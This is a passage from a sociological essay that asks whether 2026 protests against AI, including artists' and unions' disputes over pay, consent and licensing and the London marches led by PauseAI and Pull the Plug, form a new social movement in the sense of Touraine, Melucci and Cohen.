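So the dispute involves all three levels, but most of what the actors won is at the political level. They have a procedure, and an arbitrator may end up deciding the cultural question case by case. The procedure covers only work under the union's contract, so it gives them no say over synthetic performers in advertisements or games made elsewhere, let alone over the images everyone else sees.

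### What could money settle?

Demands for pay are the easiest to classify as labor disputes. Australia's Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance, a union that includes journalists, said in January 2026 that its members "have bills to pay and mouths to feed." Global Voices' *Australian creatives push back against AI theft* (2026) reports that in 2024 the union asked a parliamentary committee for a law to make AI companies compensate them. The union also wanted people to be able to opt out of AI training. Within months, British musicians were campaigning against a copyright exemption that relied on the same right to opt out.

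Consent and credit are partly about money. An actor who consents to a replica usually receives a fee. A writer's credit brings prestige and residuals, the payments writers receive when a studio reuses their work. Under the 2026 contract, a writer credited with the teleplay of an episode that has no separate story credit receives all of a fixed residual. But a fee would not satisfy performers who want no replica at all, and they may lose the job if they say so.

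A change in copyright law is a political demand, and a company can't meet it by paying an individual artist. But many campaigners want the change to create a market for licences. Edward Phelan's British petition, *Protect creators' rights*, had 10,463 signatures when the page was last recorded. Phelan wants AI companies to disclose what they train on so that creators can "negotiate licences and be fairly paid," and adds that this "isn't about rejecting technology."

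Licenses might settle the argument without paying the artists, though, because studios, publishers and record companies own many of the rights. The 2026 Hollywood contracts provide for talks with writers and actors about training licenses but don't guarantee them a share of the proceeds. Artists and media companies are campaigning together for a licensing market, but they would then have to fight each other over the money it brings in.

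The demand that art remain human work is the hardest to settle with money. If an arbitrator could award only the wage a human actor would have earned, a studio could pay it and use the synthetic performer anyway. The 2026 contract doesn't limit damages to that wage, so an award could be large enough to act as a penalty. But the union is still relying on money to discourage studios from replacing actors, and a rich enough studio might be willing to pay.

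Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which received final approval in July 2026, ended a large lawsuit but is limited evidence that money can end these conflicts. The claims concerned pirated books, and The Rio Times notes that two California judges had already found in June 2025 that AI companies' use of books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. The settlement therefore compensated authors for how Anthropic obtained its copies and did not give them a general right to refuse training.

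Artists have kept campaigning since then, but their campaigns may still be about money, since most of them had no part in the settlement and many have never been paid for the use of their work in training. A better test would be whether artists keep campaigning against generated art after an AI company licenses their work and pays them properly. If they do, the dispute was about more than income.

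### Threatened artisans

But even a demand that money cannot settle is not necessarily new. In *“New Social Movements” of the Early Nineteenth Century*, the American sociologist Calhoun (1993) argued that the supposedly new features of protest were common in the first decades of industrialization. He found concern with identity, nonnegotiable demands and the politics of everyday life among early feminists, religious communities, nationalists and workers. Many workers identified first with their craft or town, and through it came to identify with a wider class. Calhoun called the theory's historical claim "specious," but thought its questions were useful for studying movements of any period.

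His artisans are a problem for the claim that artists are a new social movement. They were defending a craft, a community and a living at once, and they "could not settle for better wages, working conditions, or health care," as even angry factory workers often could. On this account, refusing money may be a sign that an old occupation is in danger rather than that a post-industrial conflict has begun.

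Artists resemble these artisans much more than they resemble peace activists, whose livelihoods were not usually threatened by missiles. But the organizations that speak for artists bargain more like Calhoun's factory workers. A writer quoted by LAist said that every writer he knew loathed AI, yet he defended terms that let writers use it with a studio's permission. This is probably because artists own something the new industry needs. An illustrator can sell the right to train a model on old pictures, whereas a factory owner had no use for a weaver's old cloth.

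A good reply to Calhoun is that artists, unlike weavers, are fighting over the symbolic goods at the center of Touraine's programmed society. Touraine also wrote that new movements "defend the self and its creativity," while creativity motivates the entrepreneurs they oppose. Artists and AI companies both claim to stand for creativity. Touraine would not have disqualified artists for resembling artisans, because he noted that the early labor movement mixed protest against capitalism with the defense of displaced craftsmen.

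A conflict over symbolic goods can still be a labor dispute of the old kind. Film studios have produced images for more than a century, and actors have repeatedly struck over their share of the money. To contest a cultural pattern, artists would have to claim a say in how words and images are made for everyone, not only in how their own work is used. The training-data campaigns rarely do this. The actors' rule on synthetic performers comes closer, but it is a clause in an employment contract that expires in June 2030.

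## Who takes part in AI activism, and do its campaigns form one movement?

Offe claimed that the new movements drew mainly on educated employees in fields such as teaching, health and culture. This is hard to check because anyone can join a march, whereas a union knows its members and their jobs. Touraine claimed that many separate protests share one central conflict. A march in London in February 2026 offers some evidence on both claims, because it brought together people worried about extinction, art, jobs and data centers.

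The marchers seem to have included people from the occupations Offe expected, though some came to defend their own work. Their organizations have a common opponent, but it is less clear that they have a common goal.

### Which part of the middle class?

The label "new middle class" covers both social workers and engineers. In a 1989 study, the Swiss political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi tested a narrower version of the idea using survey data on the Dutch population. He divided educated employees by the kind of work they did and compared their support for movements such as the peace and environmental campaigns. Support was strongest among younger social and cultural specialists, such as teachers, social workers and people in the arts. Kriesi saw a conflict within the middle class between professionals who wanted control over their own work and the managers and technical experts who ran large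 organizations.

If he was right, generative AI should provoke opposition from these specialists, because it gives managers a new way to direct or replace their work. It is less clear that programmers would react this way, since they are closer to the technical side of Kriesi's divide.

Bagguley, in *Social Change, the Middle Class and the Emergence of “New Social Movements”*, objects to explaining new social movements by middle-class interests or values. He starts instead from the social relations that a movement grows out of and tries to change. In his account, the middle classes supply key resources for mobilizing every social movement, not only the new ones. A high proportion of graduates at a protest might therefore show only that graduates are good at organizing protests. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats social base as a sign of a new social movement, and it means that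 protesters' reasons for taking part matter at least as much as their education.

### What a survey of marchers would measure

Descriptions of AI marches suggest what kinds of people attend, but not in what proportions. A volunteer who wrote Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) met teachers, artists, programmers and writers in London who were worried about their livelihoods. Opinion polls are no substitute for surveying marchers, because most people who tell a pollster they worry about AI never go on a march.

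Research on Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group known for mass civil disobedience, shows what a proper study of participants could look like. For *A New Climate Movement?*, Saunders, Doherty and Hayes (2020) surveyed people at the group's London protests in April and October 2019, through 303 short street interviews and 232 completed questionnaires. They also collected data on 213 activists who faced charges after the April protests.

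About 86% of respondents had a degree or were studying for one, roughly twice the national proportion. Around two-thirds called themselves middle class and about 10% working class. When the researchers asked about occupations in October, many respondents were in education, health, welfare and creative work. This looks like strong support for Offe and Kriesi, but the researchers offer another explanation, which is that students, part-time workers and the self-employed can more easily spend a day at a protest because they can often choose when they work.

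A survey of AI marchers could copy most of this, but it would need to ask about occupation. Saunders and colleagues left that question out in April because people in earlier surveys had given answers too vague to classify. An AI survey would need precise answers, since Kriesi classifies programmers and teachers differently. It would also need a comparison with other protests. About 87% of participants at two climate marches in 2009 and 2010 had degrees, so a similar figure at an AI march would be little evidence of anything specific to AI activism.

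The most useful question to ask AI protesters would be about their motives. Extinction Rebellion's activists were much more likely to say they acted out of solidarity than out of self-interest. An illustrator at an AI march might have both motives. Researchers could ask marchers whether they expect AI to affect their own jobs, and whether they would keep protesting if it didn't.

The 2019 results may not apply to AI marchers, even though Extinction Rebellion later helped organize one of their marches, because people who join out of concern for their jobs may come from different backgrounds. Only a survey of the marchers themselves could show whether they do.

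### King's Cross, February 2026

PauseAI and Pull the Plug led the march of 28 February 2026. PauseAI campaigns against superintelligence. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would decide how companies should develop AI.

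The march started at OpenAI's London offices and passed those of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimates a peak attendance of 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands," which is hard to reconcile with either number.

People came for very different reasons. Three picture-book authors and illustrators worried that AI was copying their work and replacing them, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." A man with a master's degree in computational intelligence mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. A musician suggested that the authorities license only legitimate uses of AI. Many others brought up data centers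 and the water they use.

The speeches were just as mixed. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, hardly mentioned AI and spoke about corporate power. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no" each time.

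Local opponents of data centers had a looser connection to the march. Global Action Plan, which supported the march, coordinated several demonstrations against data centers around Britain on the same weekend. This is evidence that organizers cooperated, but it doesn't show that people who object to a data center near their home have joined a campaign against AI. They may care about water and electricity rather than how the computers are used.

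### Two marches in the autumn

By the end of the year the two lead organizers were holding separate marches. In November, PauseAI marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. The agency put the turnout in the hundreds, fewer than the roughly 1,000 in Mills's report.

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led a "March Against the Machines" between the same two places. Mills reports hundreds of demonstrators behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Kumar (2026) names the same organizers and route in the Telugu-language report *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, and mentions fears about jobs and inequality. Both reports come from small outlets, so the size of the march is uncertain.

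Pull The Plug's call for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, data centers, copyright theft and harm to marginalized groups, but not extinction. The boundary between the activist groups is not strict, however. In September, a Pull The Plug activist interrupted a design company's event in London and spoke about both a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone and data centers causing drought, according to Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*.

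The separate marches suggest that the February coalition was an agreement to share an event and not yet a common organization. They don't prove that the groups had quarrelled, and PauseAI's supporters may well have gone to both marches.

### A common opponent, several answers

Despite these differences, Touraine would look for a single conflict with a shared opponent and a shared stake. The opponent is fairly easy to identify. Protesters directed the chants in February and the giant heads in December at the largest technology companies, and Pull the Plug says it wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI." PauseAI also opposes these companies, though it hopes to win over some of their leaders.

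There is also a candidate for the stake. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer thought the question of who will control the infrastructure that builds and runs AI underlay the marchers' concerns. PauseAI similarly complains that companies are racing ahead without democratic consent. If everyone on the march wanted the public to decide what AI is for, the dispute over AI would be a central conflict in Touraine's sense.

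But the groups disagree about who should make decisions about AI. PauseAI would leave them to governments, Pull the Plug to citizens' assemblies, and many artists to each copyright owner. A victory for one group could leave the others' demands unmet. If governments agreed to PauseAI's treaty, illustrators would still be competing with existing image generators, and data centers would still need water to run them. Similarly, AI companies could pay every illustrator for a license and the race to superintelligence would continue.

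Touraine's comparison with the early labor movement would answer this objection, since the coalition is less than a year old and the labor movement took much longer to come together. But the same answer could be given for any collection of protests, so it doesn't help distinguish a movement that is still forming from campaigns that will never form one.

Melucci's approach works better here because it treats unity as something people have to produce and examines how they do it. People at the February march did this quite openly. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down." Lurken said that concern about present harms need not compete with concern about future catastrophes. After the march, people discussed their fears in small groups, where the organizers welcomed disagreement.

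People who want royalties and people who fear extinction can shout "Slow down" together because the slogan is vague. The December call accommodated differences in another way, by inviting people to sign up for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, so marchers could keep the identity they already had.

Pull the Plug also fits the everyday side of Melucci's theory better than PauseAI does. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer described sharing vegan food and talking openly after the February march as "a small way of modelling the world many of us want to build." Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised an evening of placard-making and food before the December march, and a people's assembly after it. Melucci thought a movement's way of organizing could itself be a message, which here is that ordinary people can discuss AI and make decisions about it. These events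 are still much more limited than the alternative ways of life he found in Milan.

### Is "AI" too vague a target?

A coalition against AI may also be confused about what it opposes. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* that "AI" doesn't refer to any single, clear thing. People use the word for a computing technique, a particular model, a chatbot, a network of data centers or an imagined future system, and they often switch between these meanings without noticing. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures on chatbots' water use. A criticism of one may not apply to the others.

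Luccioni and LaCroix add that the confusion helps AI companies. When protesters treat AI as one powerful agent, they repeat the companies' story about what they are selling. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account of a moral panic, public figures and the media exaggerate the threat from a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix think the panic over AI is inverted, because the loudest warnings come from people who run and fund AI companies. Saying that a product could destroy civilization also advertises its power. Meanwhile, the public pays less attention to particular harms and to the people responsible for them.

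The point about vagueness is a good one, and some marchers agree with it. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a San Francisco march in July 2026 because it made one exact demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), he writes that he would have stayed away from a march about the diffuse idea of "AI BAD." But such a narrow demand would probably not have brought the illustrators or the data center campaigners to King's Cross.

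The claim that protest helps the companies is less convincing. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves report that New York State, San Francisco, Thailand and other places have temporarily halted data center construction amid public opposition and strain on local resources. Companies that need more data centers are unlikely to welcome this. Calling the reaction a panic also assumes that people's fear is out of proportion to the danger, but the hacking by AI agents that Foot links to PauseAI's September surge was more than an advertising story.

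For Touraine's theory, vagueness about the technology matters less than vagueness about the opponent. Workers knew who their employer was without needing a precise definition of industry. Pull the Plug's phrase "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" leaves "AI" undefined but makes it clear enough whose power the group opposes.

### Strategy or identity

Resource mobilization theory can explain much of this without reference to a central conflict. Cohen (1985), in *Strategy or Identity*, compares it with what she calls the identity-oriented approach, in which she includes Touraine and Melucci. She thinks each approach leaves out the other's main concern. Resource mobilization theorists focus mainly on aggregate data and say little about how participants understand themselves. The identity theorists assume a post-industrial society in which everything is new by definition, so they prejudge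 what they ought to find out. She argues that the two approaches are not necessarily incompatible and could inform each other.

The strategic approach is strongest at explaining the role of allies. A PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and the February march drew about 300 after a second organization helped recruit them. Lurken had helped build Extinction Rebellion, which later co-organized the December march. An existing network of climate activists explains this growth more simply than a sudden change in how Londoners think about information.

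The theory only partly explains why PauseAI surged in September, after giving much the same warning for three years. It doesn't predict the news stories that set off the surge, but it does explain why an organization that already had a website, local chapters and a demand to make could take advantage of them.

Funding may help explain why the autumn marches were separate. PauseAI relies partly on grants from people who worry about catastrophic AI, while Pull the Plug asks the public for donations and let people pay what they could for buses to the December march. Each group therefore has a reason to keep its own message visible to its supporters. This explanation is a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the explanation that the groups disagree over the future of post-industrial society.

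Strategy also helps explain why opponents of data centers have had more visible success than opponents of superintelligence. A data center needs land, power and permits, so a city or state can stop it. Stopping superintelligence would require rival governments to agree and to check on one another. This difference would exist even if members of both campaigns were equally committed.

Research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw before the march report appeared, found that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Strategically, this suggests that coalitions should talk more about weapons. But the marchers whom the reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had come because of other issues and had not been following it, even though it was dominating headlines that week.

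The strategic approach doesn't explain why people felt they belonged on the same march. It explains little about why an illustrator would spend six hours on a flag for a protest that is unlikely to win her anything soon. It also doesn't explain why someone concerned about copyright would see someone concerned about water as an ally. Melucci asked questions of this kind, which can't be answered by studying the organizers' budgets.

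Cohen argues that the movements of the 1980s were new in their "self-limiting radicalism." Activists wanted far-reaching democratic reform but gave up on revolution. They accepted parliaments and markets, were willing to debate their own values, and treated their democratic associations as ends in themselves. Pull the Plug fits this description well. It wants citizens to have binding power over AI, most of its supporters don't want to abolish the technology, and it makes discussion part of its protests.

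Cohen, however, was contrasting these activists with the revolutionaries of the 1960s, and the Hollywood unions also accept parliaments and markets. Pull the Plug's assemblies are the part of her description that would set it apart, if members keep holding them when there is no march to plan. Neither a union's bargaining committee nor PauseAI's press operation provides an equivalent.
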